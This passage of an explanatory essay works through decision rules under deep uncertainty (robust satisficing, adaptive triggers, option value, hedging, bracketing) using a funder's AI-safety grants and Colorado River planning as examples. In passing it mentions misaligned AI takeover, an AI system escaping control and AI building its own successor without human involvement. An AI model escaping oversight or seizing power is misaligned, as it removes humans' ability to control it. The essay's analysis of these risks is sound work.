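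The funder can apply the rule to her four options, using her three probability distributions in place of scenarios. Suppose she counts an option as good enough if its expected value is at least −3. The training course (C), worth 2, 0.5 and −2.2, passes on all three distributions, and so does making no grant (D), worth 0 on each. The research grant (A), worth 6, 2 and −4, and the campaign (B), worth 9, −2 and −8, both fail on the third. The rule therefore selects both the training course and making no grant, although the course is not the best option on any distribution.

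This verdict looks odd, because a coin toss between the research grant and no grant beats the course on all three distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a test that an option must pass, then choosing among the options that pass on other grounds, for example by removing any option that another beats on every distribution. If the funder counts the coin toss as an option, she can drop the course.

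She can also redesign the research grant, which fails by only one unit. If its effects are proportional to its size, a grant three quarters as large would be worth 4.5, 1.5 and −3, and would pass on every distribution. Or she could keep the full amount and fund different research. Under the third distribution, people who keep control of AI usually lock in something bad, so she might fund research on AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power.

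All of this depends on the floor of −3. The table shows the number of distributions on which each option passes at other floors.

| Floor | A: research grant | B: campaign | C: training course | D: no grant | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | A, C and D |
| −3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | C and D |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | D |
| +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| +7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |

She could justify any of the four options by moving the floor. The rule also ignores how far an option lies above or below the floor. With the floor at −3, an option worth 100, 100 and −3.1 would lose to making no grant. The river planners had a physical reason to care about 3,500 feet, since the dam stops producing power just below it. The funder has no similar reason to accept −3 but not −3.1, so she should fix the floor in advance, as she does with her rule.

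### Mogensen and Thorstad's defence

Mogensen and Thorstad first argue for robust satisficing because it takes every distribution into account, while under the liberal rule, maximality, maximin and the Hurwicz rule, one or two distributions determine the result. An option that is best on someone's best-guess distribution may be disastrous on others that the evidence allows.

That doesn't explain why the funder should ask for "good enough" instead of "best". Choosing the option that comes out best on the largest share of her distributions would also be robust. Mogensen and Thorstad answer by treating the distributions as voters. Her choice is then like an election in which each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Such elections can go wrong when similar candidates split the vote.

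Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want the tax alone, so the combination wins. If the ballot instead lists two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable. Most supporters of one combined version would accept the other, so the tax alone no longer wins because of the split. Robust satisficing works like approval voting. This matters to a funder because she can divide any grant into as many versions as she likes, by amount, date or recipient.

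The argument works only if "good enough" means meeting a fixed threshold. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making usually define it as low regret instead, and an option's regret can change when another option is added. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret because planners want choices that won't look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that an added option not change how the others rank. They also think a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better, because runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

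The funder's floor of −3 limits the harm that her grant does, but whether a future is a catastrophe depends on how bad it is overall. When the last section added the value of the world without any grant, the lowest totals were −14 for the research grant, −11 for the campaign, −18 for the course and −20 for no grant. If she counts any future worse than −15 as a catastrophe, the research grant and the campaign pass in every scenario while the course and no grant fail, which reverses the earlier verdict.

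Mogensen and Thorstad argue that approval voting is better than voting for a single favourite, but they admit that some other voting method without a threshold might be better still.

### What counting scenarios assumes

Analysts use these methods because they don't trust anyone's probabilities, but counting scenarios can implicitly assign probabilities. If each scenario counts once, the share of scenarios in which an option passes equals its probability of passing when all the scenarios are equally likely.

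With a floor of −3, the research grant passes on two of the funder's three distributions, or 67%. If she split the first into ten near-copies, as in the earlier argument against counting each distribution as a vote, the share would rise to 92%. If she instead split the third, which the grant fails, the share would fall to 17%.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply on behalf of people who use a representor. A probability measures how likely each item on a list is to be the true one, so if the funder's evidence supports the whole set of distributions and no single member is correct, the share of the set that favours an option is not a probability. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, because analysts often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there are correct ones. The reply fails for scenarios themselves, because exactly one future will happen.

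The choice of scenarios can affect the result as much as the number of them. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that when the federal agency published its draft plans for the Colorado, some experts objected that the flow estimates didn't allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring. *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty*, which also concerns the Colorado basin, warns that treating every value in a range as equally likely and every factor as independent can bias which policies look most robust, even if analysts do so to be neutral. The funder had the same problem when trimming the top of one range lowered her share of positive results from 54% to 49%.

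A scenario in which the grant does serious harm by a plausible route still deserves her attention, whether it is one of ten or one of a thousand. To check the ranking, she can ask someone who opposes the grant to write a second set of scenarios and see whether the same option comes first.

### Plans with signposts and triggers

If no fixed plan does well everywhere, analysts often design an adaptive plan, which changes as events unfold. It specifies signposts to monitor and triggers, the values at which the plan changes. In a 2012 study of the Colorado River, a simulated manager monitored the levels of the two reservoirs and the river's recent flow. Whenever these fell below set values, the manager added the next measure from a list that included water conservation and desalination. Later simulations showed that earlier triggers prevented more shortages but could cost more.

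In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend triggers for AI policy, suggesting that planners revise any assumption of slow progress once AI systems can complete several-week software projects without help or have substantially automated more than half of AI research. The funder could build similar triggers into her research grant by paying it in two halves.

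| Signpost | Trigger | What she does with the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI systems have automated | It passes 50% | She moves the money to work that can finish within months |
| How the company uses the new safety methods | It cites them to justify releasing a model early | She stops the payment and funds independent testing |
| Who controls the most capable systems | A single project gains a clear lead | She funds research on AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power |

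A trigger is useful only if the funder can observe it in time to act. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments may be too slow if progress is fast. They add that AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated but may not want to share the figures. The funder could make access to those figures a condition of the grant.

Flexible plans can make it hard for the people who depend on them to plan ahead. In *Federal Colorado River plan leaves states guessing every two years*, Becker quotes a manager at Southern California's largest water supplier, who says it can deal with one cut but can't plan for the future if another may follow every two years. New water projects usually take decades to build. Similarly, a research group that might lose half its money at short notice may struggle to hire good people, so a grant with many triggers could achieve less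 than a smaller one without any.

### Applications to AI policy

Sarma and colleagues write about when artificial general intelligence might arrive and how governments should prepare for a range of dates. They treat forecasts as scenarios for planning, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. They also point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. The funder also needs to know how much a law or a research programme would shift the probability of each attractor state.

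*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends Robust Decision Making. AI companies already use some triggers for action. OpenAI, for example, requires stricter safeguards when a model reaches a capability level that it labels High or Critical. Mengesha objects that each trigger works inside one company and doesn't cover problems that spread beyond it, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. The paper proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in each scenario, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Companies may resist because a public commitment limits their freedom and a false alarm could be expensive.

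Both works deal with nearer-term outcomes than lock-in. Sarma and colleagues focus on timing and preparation, and Mengesha on accidents and emergencies. A registry could make a takeover less likely by helping companies respond to an escaped AI system, but the funder would still have to judge what kind of future would follow.

### What river planners can check

Planners on the Colorado River can compare their model with more than a century of measurements. The agreement that divided the river among the states assumed an average flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year, based on too short a record, from 1906 to 1921. Continued measurement revealed how large the mistake was, with flow averaging only 12.9 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2024.

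The funder can't check a model of lock-in in this way. She could run her formula for the four attractor states 1,200 times, but the results would only recombine the ranges she had put in. With the probabilities from estimate 1a, scenario discovery would only return the condition she had already found with her sign tests, that a benevolent human lock-in must be worth more than about twice as much as a rogue AI one. The planners' finding about the ten-year drought has the same form, but they could compare it with the worst drought on record, and she has no record of either kind of lock-in.

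Mogensen and Thorstad note that nobody has yet seen how decisions made with Robust Decision Making turn out over the very long term. The failure of older methods under deep uncertainty doesn't show that this one will succeed. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem right.

The funder can still use the method for the early links on her map, where she can get evidence. She can test a proposed law against scenarios in which companies move abroad, AI progress speeds up or a new government repeals it, and compare each with what happened to earlier laws. She should also place her triggers among those early links, because a trigger that goes off only once a lock-in has begun leaves her with nothing to adjust. A water manager who reacts too late, by contrast, may get another chance after a wet winter.

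## Waiting, learning and spreading resources

If nobody can tell today whether the research grant would do good, the funder could also pay for a study and put off her decision until she has an answer. Or she could divide the money among projects that would go wrong in different circumstances. She has to trace the effects of either option on lock-in as she would for any grant, even though both look like safe responses to uncertainty.

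### What the chance to wait is worth

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose the grant would turn out to be worth either +10 or −10, and the funder's credence p that it is +10 runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Making the grant now is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which runs from −2 to +2, so the sign isn't robust.

Now suppose a study would tell her the sign. She would make the grant if the answer was +10 and keep the money otherwise. Let h be the chance that lock-in comes before she can use the answer, in which case the grant achieves nothing. Waiting is then worth

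(1 − h) × 10p,

or 1 − h times something between 4 and 6. That is positive on every estimate unless lock-in is certain to come first, because the study lets her avoid the −10.

Waiting also has to be better than making the grant now. The comparison is closest at p = 0.6, where the grant is worth 2 today and waiting is worth 6(1 − h), so waiting is better on every estimate if h is below two thirds. If h is higher, making the grant now is better at 0.6 but waiting is still better at 0.4, so she can't rank the two. A late grant may also keep only a fraction k of its effect, in which case waiting is better on every estimate only if (1 − h) × k is more than one third.

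The table adds some complications one at a time.

| What she assumes | Value of waiting | Value of waiting minus value of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| h is 0.2 and the study is always right | 3.2 to 4.8 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| h is 0.8 and the study is always right | 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| h is 0.2 and the study is right 80% of the time | 1.6 to 3.2 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| h is 0.2, the study is always right, and waiting itself shifts lock-in by −5 to +5 | −1.8 to 9.8 | −2.2 to 10.2 |

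A funder who waits can still shift lock-in through her effect on other people. A promising team may turn to a backer who wants faster products, or other funders may become more careful because she publicly asked for better evidence. If these side effects could be worth anything from −5 to +5, waiting loses its robust sign, since it would be worth between −1 and +11 even with no risk of an early lock-in. To restore the robust sign when h is 0.2, she needs a reason to rule out side effects worse than −3.2. For waiting to also beat acting on every estimate, she needs a reason to rule out any worse than −2.8.

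### Whether learning always helps

The value of information is how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who assigns a single probability to each possibility. She can always keep her original plan, and she changes it only if another plan looks better.

Steele and Bradley (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise credences. New evidence can widen a person's range of credences, as it did when Jane questioned the executive, and the wider range may lead them to pick an option they would have rejected beforehand. Steele and Bradley prefer decision theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to avoid it. On their view, the funder could reasonably take a free study, but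 she can't assume that it will help.

A real study also costs money and can be wrong. If it gives the right answer with probability a and she follows it, waiting is worth

(1 − h) × 10 × (a + p − 1).

At p = 0.4 this is positive only if a is above 0.6. She might expect that accuracy from a study of whether an AI company's safety team can delay a release, because former employees can tell her what happened last time. She has no such record for studies of whether a human lock-in would be better than a rogue AI one. If she thinks their accuracy could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, waiting is worth between −0.8 and +4 when h is 0.2, so she can no longer tell whether its value is positive or negative.

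Some of DiGiovanni's critics reply that people mostly discover new considerations by getting involved in a field, so the funder should compare long-term policies instead of single acts. Suppose a familiar kind of grant yields 1 unit a year. An unfamiliar kind might yield 2 a year, or it might do 50 units of harm once, after which she would go back to the familiar kind. If she has T years and the chance of the good result is p, trying it is worthwhile when

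p × T > (1 − p) × 50.

| Years left | Chance of the good result above which she should try it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 83% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 500 | 9% |

With 500 years left, trying it is better for every value of p from 0.15 to 0.9. DiGiovanni agrees that this argument works for some T but objects that we don't know T. He adds that the funder would have to learn all the considerations that the sign depends on, not just some new ones, and this could take far longer. His objection is especially strong for AI, because someone who expects a lock-in within ten years would need to be at least 83% confident in an intervention this dangerous before trying it. The model does support small trials whose worst result is mild. If the possible harm were 1 unit instead of 50, 9% confidence would be enough even with ten years left.

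### How soon lock-in might come

The funder's estimate of h depends on the length of her study and on how soon she expects a lock-in. If the chance of lock-in is the same every year, h reaches two thirds after these periods:

| Chance of lock-in each year | Longest wait that still beats acting on every estimate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 54 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 5 years |
| 40% | 2 years |

Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely. *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI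 of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100. The Institute's definition is demanding because it requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Neither forecast is about lock-in, which could follow such a system within months, after decades or not at all. The forecasts also matter much less for a short study than for a long one. Suppose the study ends in late 2028. If Clark is right and lock-in always follows at once, h is about 0.6, still just below two thirds. On the experts' dates, h is close to zero. In both cases, a perfect study would therefore beat acting, whichever estimate of p is used. If h is 0.6, a study that is right 80% of the time would not always beat acting, because at p = 0.6 it would be worth only 1.6.

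For a ten-year wait, someone who shares Clark's expectations might put h at 0.9, while someone who trusts the expert panel might put it at 0.1. At 0.9, waiting is worth 0.4 to 0.6, and the funder can't rank it against acting. At 0.1, waiting is worth 3.6 to 5.4 and is clearly better than acting. Clark works for a company that is trying to build such systems, and he was stating his own judgement. But experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, so the funder has no good reason to rule out either estimate. Slowing AI development would lower h for every study, though a campaign for a slowdown could backfire too.

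### The case for building capacity

If the funder has nothing good to do now, she might help people do good later. This capacity-building covers research into which interventions work, saving money, training people and gaining influence.

In *The best reason to give later*, Christiano (2013) argues that donors will probably be able to identify better opportunities in the near future than they can now. People have carefully assessed only a small fraction of charitable projects, and the best and worst of those differ greatly. He expects most learning to come from what people do rather than from the passage of time, so donors would mostly stop learning if they all stopped giving. He therefore recommends delaying ordinary grants but not the few activities that produce most of the knowledge.

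Christiano also told Stafforini, in *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, how he weighed three reasons for giving sooner:

- **Good deeds compound.** He thinks that most of them soon spread out through the economy and then grow no faster than it does, which is slower than invested money.
- **Today's problems may disappear.** He sees no sign that the world is running out of important problems, and thinks those of 50 years from now may matter more.
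- **Other donors will take the best opportunities.** He finds this fairly compelling but thinks people overestimate it. A group that starts with 0.1% of all giving can outgrow the rest by 20% a year for only about 40 years before it accounts for everything.

His reply about disappearing problems is much weaker for a funder worried about lock-in, because after a lock-in later donors would still have plenty of problems to work on but couldn't solve the most important ones.

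*Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Tomasik 2013) compares us with Socrates trying to work out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates couldn't have answered the question, but he could have encouraged the kind of thinking that eventually answered it. Tomasik would likewise leave hard questions to better-informed successors, though their main failing might be that they no longer share our values. He therefore favours promoting wisdom and cooperation over intelligence or economic growth, since faster growth may bring dangerous technologies sooner. He also warns that people can become too absorbed in preparation and that some unusual causes need direct support now.

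In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that if no current project would help the far future much, society as a whole could fund research to find one, or set up a fund that pays out when one appears. Anyone who says that nothing can be done must therefore believe that no useful action exists now, that almost certainly none ever will, and that research couldn't discover one. Although this is a strong answer to someone who thinks our influence on the far future is negligible, it is a weaker answer to DiGiovanni, who thinks our influence may be large but can't tell whether it is good or bad.

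Greaves and MacAskill also think a long-term fund's growth would outweigh the risk that future governments misuse the money, even though they expect lower returns than in the past. A 90% chance of misuse within a century is equivalent to a risk of only about 2% a year, while stocks and housing returned around 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. As a precedent, they mention that Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and that Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million by 1990.

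The funder also has to account for the risk of lock-in. With a 5% annual return and a 2% annual risk of losing the fund, the expected amount grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029 each year. A chance of lock-in above about 2.8% a year outweighs that growth. If the chance is 10% a year, saving $1 million for 20 years leaves her an expected $215,000 to spend before lock-in. Saving would then be worthwhile only if she expected each dollar to do nearly five times as much good later as it would now.

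### Side effects of building capacity

DiGiovanni replies that we also don't know whether the side effects of capacity-building are good or bad. He separates forms with a large footprint, such as building a movement, spreading values and gaining influence over AI companies or governments, from those with a small footprint. The small-footprint forms include saving money, doing research and sharing it selectively, and getting to know a few influential people with very similar priorities.

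The argument for high-profile work is that the future should go better if people who share our values have more power. DiGiovanni objects that power has many parts, such as access to advanced AI, influence over armies and the ability to bargain, and that gaining one may mean losing another. Helping the United States win a race to AGI, for example, might strengthen liberal democratic values but also make a takeover by misaligned AI more likely. Supporters can fairly answer that people who try to gain influence usually end up with more of it. But the funder also needs to know what people will do with that influence and how their rivals will respond.

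Training researchers can do good or harm, because graduates choose their own employers. Suppose every graduate either works on safety or speeds up AI, and one who speeds up AI does three times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. A training course then helps only if more than three quarters of its graduates work on safety. The funder can estimate that share by following up earlier graduates, but the ratio of harm to good is much harder to check.

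DiGiovanni's examples of harm from low-profile work are less dramatic. If the funder saves her money, other donors may copy her and fail to support something good that couldn't wait. If she spends her evenings studying which interventions are robust, she may be drawn to a worse project than she would otherwise have chosen. He admits that these examples may sound like nitpicks, but thinks that is only because we pay too much attention to intended consequences.

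A reader of the series answered him in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*. Learning helps people in many fields, and the reader sees no reason for it to stop helping when the goal is to benefit everyone impartially. Our future selves will differ from us, but perhaps not enough to make their extra knowledge useless to us. The reader admits that gaining knowledge takes resources, but still finds it odd that trying to become less clueless would be no better than acting at random.

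The reader's argument is convincing for private research on questions that the funder can settle. Such research has small side effects that she can limit, and it could bring the full benefit of avoiding a harmful grant. If the cost and side effects of a private study lie between −1 and 0, it is still worth 2.2 to 4.8 when h is 0.2 and the study is always right. DiGiovanni's argument is stronger if the study can't answer the question or if publishing it could change what others do. A private study of how often AI companies ignore safety research could reasonably have a robust sign, but showing this for a large public institute for AI strategy would take much more evidence.

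### Hedging

Hedging means choosing projects together so that one does well where another does badly. For example, project X might be worth 5 under one probability distribution and −3 under another, while project Y is worth −2 and 4.

| Choice | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 5 | −3 |
| Y alone | −2 | 4 |
| X and Y together | 3 | 1 |

Neither project alone is positive on both distributions, but doing both is. If effects are proportional to spending, any split that gives X between 29% and 57% of the money is positive on both. The funder gives up some possible benefit by splitting, since X alone would be better on distribution 1 and Y alone on distribution 2.

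*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (St Jules, 2020) develops the idea with three made-up interventions. The first helps poor people, but might harm farmed animals because people who live longer eat more meat. The second helps farmed animals, and the third helps wild animals. The table gives the range of possible effects from one unit of spending on each intervention.

| Intervention | Effect on humans | Effect on farmed animals | Effect on wild animals |
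|---|---|---|---|
| For humans (H) | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| For farmed animals (F) | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| For wild animals (W) | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| One unit of H, four of F and five of W | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each intervention might harm at least one group, but the portfolio helps all three even in the worst case. St Jules concludes that a consequentialist who could choose this portfolio should not do nothing. He also favors portfolios that are good on every plausible view, but calls this a personal preference.

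A commenter pointed out that if the effects on the three groups can be added together, W alone is worth at least 100 − 10 − 10 = 80, so a positive total doesn't require the portfolio. St Jules accepted this for his example but replied that moral uncertainty may prevent people from adding effects on different species, and that interventions may depend on the same unknown facts. For instance, A and B could each be worth anything from −1 to 2 and still always add up to 1, if B does well exactly when A does badly. He admitted that such exact cancellation is unrealistic.

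X and Y show how a less exact version can work. Someone who knew only that X is worth −3 to 5 and Y −2 to 4 would add the ranges, get −5 to 9, and miss the hedge. The funder can find it only if she tracks each project's value under each distribution. She therefore has to know in advance which circumstances make each project fail, and the two projects have to fail in opposite circumstances. St Jules gives an everyday example. If fish becomes more expensive, people may eat more chicken, and vice versa. Raising both prices can reduce consumption of both, and anyone can check this with sales figures.

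The funder's research grant and her campaign for stricter laws don't hedge each other, because both do harm on the third of her earlier distributions, where human control tends to end badly. Research on AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power might hedge the grant better. It would take some engineers away from preventing AI takeover but make tyranny less likely, so it might be worth −1, −1 and 5 on the three distributions. Adding these to the grant's 6, 2 and −4 would give 5, 1 and 1. But the 5 may be too high. If the refusals fail when a determined ruler retrains the system, the value might be only 3, and equal funding would leave the pair at −1 on the third distribution.

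She might not have to pay for both halves, because other donors already fund much of the work on controlling AI. St Jules asks whether people should choose portfolios as individuals or as a community, and doubts that there is any fundamental reason to choose as a community. This matters because if other people have already funded X, adding Y makes the combined total positive on both distributions, but the difference her own grant makes is still −2 or 4. Hedging therefore helps someone who is choosing the whole package.

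St Jules adds that people can sometimes deal with a project's harmful side effects later. DiGiovanni objects that this fails if the harm has become irreversible by the time anyone knows how to fix it. His objection is decisive for lock-in, so the funder has to pay for the second half of her hedge early enough for it to work before a lock-in begins.

### When to stop waiting

Each strategy can have a robust sign under some conditions, and the funder can check many of them before she commits any money.

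| Strategy | What she needs to show | What most easily goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The study is reliable enough, ends in time and could change her decision | It answers an easier question |
| Saving money | Growth and better spending outweigh the risks of losing the fund and of lock-in | She never finds a reason to spend it |
| Training people | Enough graduates do useful work to outweigh any who speed up AI | She counts graduates and not what they do |
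| Gaining influence | The people who gain it will use it well, and rivals' reactions won't outweigh the benefit | Allies change their aims once they have power |
| Hedging | The projects fail in opposite circumstances, and she can fund both in time | One hidden assumption makes both fail |

Funders can drift into preparation without deciding that it is best. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy once wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he ended up almost entirely creating knowledge and helping new people into the field. That may have been the right choice, but work chosen because the other options were ruled out still needs to be tested.

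"More research" has probably become a default if nobody can name a result that would lead to a grant, if each report mainly recommends another report, or if the decision date keeps moving while nobody updates h. Tomasik's model of undiscovered considerations suggests why this can go on for so long. He imagines someone who discovers five considerations about donating blood, worth 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1. Their average is 1, but the standard error, a measure of how far off that average might be, is 2.6. If later considerations varied as much, it would take about 134 of them to reduce the standard error to half the average. He also reports Magnus Vinding's objection that a new consideration can change the meaning of all the old ones, so even 134 may be too low.

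The funder can set a stopping point with the same arithmetic that justified waiting. Suppose her first study has moved her credence that the grant does good to between 0.6 and 0.7, so making it now is worth 2 to 4. Another year of study has a chance q of settling the sign, and the chance of lock-in during that year is 10%. Continuing is worth

0.9 × [q × 10p + (1 − q) × (20p − 10)].

On every estimate, another year of study is better if q is above about 15%, and making the grant now is better if q is below about 6%. Between those figures she can't rank the two. To estimate q, she can look at how many comparable studies have settled anything. Before she pays for the next study, she should write down the closing date and the result that would change her mind. If her credence still runs from 0.4 to 0.6 on that date and she has no reason to expect a further study to do better, she will have to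 choose without knowing whether the grant's long-run effect would be good or bad.

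## What can guide the choice when total effects cannot be compared

When the funder's deadline arrives, her estimates still conflict on whether the research grant's total effect would be good or bad. Under maximality, she may make the grant or not. She still has to do something with the money, so she needs a reason that doesn't require knowing the total effect. She could judge the options only by the effects she can compare. She could follow her best guess, on the grounds that she has nothing to lose. Or she could turn to moral reasons, such as honesty and keeping promises, which don't seem to require predictions about the far future.

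### Bracketing the far future

Bracketing means setting aside the effects one cannot compare and choosing based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea using Mogensen's example of two charities. DiGiovanni, who argues most firmly that total effects are incomparable, co-wrote the paper.

Their example has three beneficiaries: a child whom bednets would save from malaria, a sick child whose wish Make-A-Wish would grant, and future generations, whom they treat as one. The nets are worth 10 to the first child, and the wish is worth 1 to the second. Future generations get −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish. If she pays for nets, it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, because saving lives may increase the population. The totals are:

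- **Make-A-Wish:** 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
- **Bednets, if the chance is 0.3:** 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15
- **Bednets, if the chance is 0.8:** 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60

Make-A-Wish is worth 6 on every distribution and the nets are worth between −60 and 15, so the donor can't rank them. But if she looks only at the two children, the nets are better by 10 to 1. The ranking varies across distributions only because of the effects on future generations, and she can't tell which donation would be better for them. On the bracketing view, she therefore has a clear reason to buy nets, because they are better for the children and future generations give her no reason to prefer either charity.

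According to bracketing, the donor ought to buy the nets even though they might have the worse total effect and she has no grounds for denying it. Bracketing does not estimate the total effect.

### Two ways to bracket

Kollin and colleagues define two versions of bracketing. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor takes the beneficiaries one at a time, drops everyone for whom she can't rank the options, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare lets her rank the options. A group counts as largest if adding anyone else would make the ranking impossible. She prefers an option if it is better for at least one of these groups and the other option is better for none of them. Under both versions, she chooses the nets in the charity example.

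They differ in the following case. Two grants, F and G, affect Ana, Ben and Carla. The results depend on whether a law passes, and the donor's credence that it will could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | F, law passes | F, law fails | G, law passes | G, law fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Carla | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

Ana is better off with F whatever happens. Ben does better with F only if the chance of the law passing is above two thirds, and Carla only if it is below one third. The donor can't rank the grants for Ben or Carla, so under bottom-up bracketing she ignores them both and chooses F for Ana's sake. But G produces 20 units in total and F produces 11, whether or not the law passes, so her choice violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its total is higher however the facts turn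 out. Under top-down bracketing, she considers all three people together and chooses G because it is better for the group. Kollin and colleagues favour the top-down version for this reason.

That version also has an odd result. Suppose the donor adds Dan, whose prospects are the same as Ana's, and divides the work between two colleagues, one responsible for Ana and Ben and the other for Carla and Dan. Both colleagues would choose F, the first for Ana's sake and the second for Dan's. Someone looking at all four people would choose G, by 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this result, because Ben and Carla provide a strong reason for G only when somebody considers them together. A foundation that used top-down bracketing could therefore get the wrong answer if separate teams assessed the effects on separate groups.

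### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions can also produce cycles. Here the donor again knows nothing about the chance that the law will pass.

| Grant | Ana, either way | Ben, law passes | Ben, law fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| L | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| M | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The donor can't rank K and L for Ben, and Ana prefers K, so K beats L. L beats M for the same reason. But M beats K, because its total is higher whether the law passes (10 against 4) or fails (20 against 12). The ranking is circular because the donor leaves Ben out of the first two comparisons but includes him in the third.

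Some philosophers hold that, by definition, "better than" can't go in a circle. Kollin and colleagues reply that their ranking is about which option to choose, so it need not obey the logic of "better". They suggest a rule that, when all three grants are available, permits any of them but still excludes a slightly worse copy of K.

The cycle becomes more worrying when offers arrive one after another. Suppose the donor has K and can swap it now for the slightly worse copy. If she refuses, someone will offer her L, and if she refuses that, M. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take M over K. Refusing L would therefore leave her with M, and she prefers L to M, so she would accept L. This means that refusing the copy would leave her with L, and she prefers the copy to L, just as she prefers K to L. She takes the copy, although she could have kept K by refusing every offer.

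To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues have her first discard every plan that a comparison of totals rules out. M has a higher total than K and the copy whatever happens, so she discards the plans that end with either of them. She then applies bracketing to the two remaining plans and chooses L. This prevents the needless loss, but Kollin and colleagues are not confident that it is the best rule for a series of choices. They suspect that it sometimes fails to recommend gathering information when a sensible person would gather it. This is a serious gap for the funder, since a study could show her how a grant affects people she is now setting aside.

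### Who or what counts as a beneficiary

The answer can also depend on how the donor divides up the consequences, a difficulty DiGiovanni raised before the bracketing paper appeared. A donor might say she is sure the nets save lives and clueless about their other effects, which favours the nets. She could equally say she is sure the nets slightly increase one particular danger to a vast happy future and clueless about their other effects, which counts against them. Similarly, the AI funder could pick out either the takeovers that better control methods would prevent or the coups they would make possible, and call the rest unclear.

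Bracketing by person takes away this freedom, because the donor has to consider everything that might happen to each person before deciding whether to drop them. Almost any act changes which people are later born, as in Greaves's example of the delayed pedestrians. Some happy people will exist only if the donor makes the grant, and others only if she doesn't. If never existing counts as zero welfare, the grant is clearly better for everyone in the first group and clearly worse for everyone in the second. She can't drop either group, and the conflict between them may leave her with no verdict, even on bednets.

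Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. The funder can ask whether the grant would make life in Europe in 2150 better or worse, find that she can't tell, and drop that region without asking who would live there. Clifton thinks this version is much more likely to give useful answers, but he admits that, unlike persons, such regions don't seem to matter morally. He is open to this still being the best version available, but a funder who adopts it is choosing her units partly because they give the answers she expected.

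### The case for starting with individuals

An essay defending the bottom-up version shared second prize in the 2026 competition. Its author, whose pseudonym Aldred and Tremlett give as Impartial Partially, thinks that individuals are the source of altruistic reasons. Ana would object to G because of her own welfare. Given what the donor knows, Ben and Carla have no reason to object to either grant. Since one person opposes G and nobody opposes F, an altruist should choose F. On this view, statewise dominance fails because applying it means adding people's welfare together before considering what each person has at stake.

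An infinite case supports the idea that totals can hide something important. Suppose an endless line of people has one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If each of them becomes 100 units better off, the line still has exactly one person at every level, so anyone who looked only at the overall pattern would miss the improvement. This is a good argument for keeping track of individuals. It is a weaker argument for choosing F, because with three people the totals are well defined. The donor knows that Ben and Carla together will gain 20 from G and only 10 from F, and it seems strange to ignore this just because she doesn't know which of them will get the gain.

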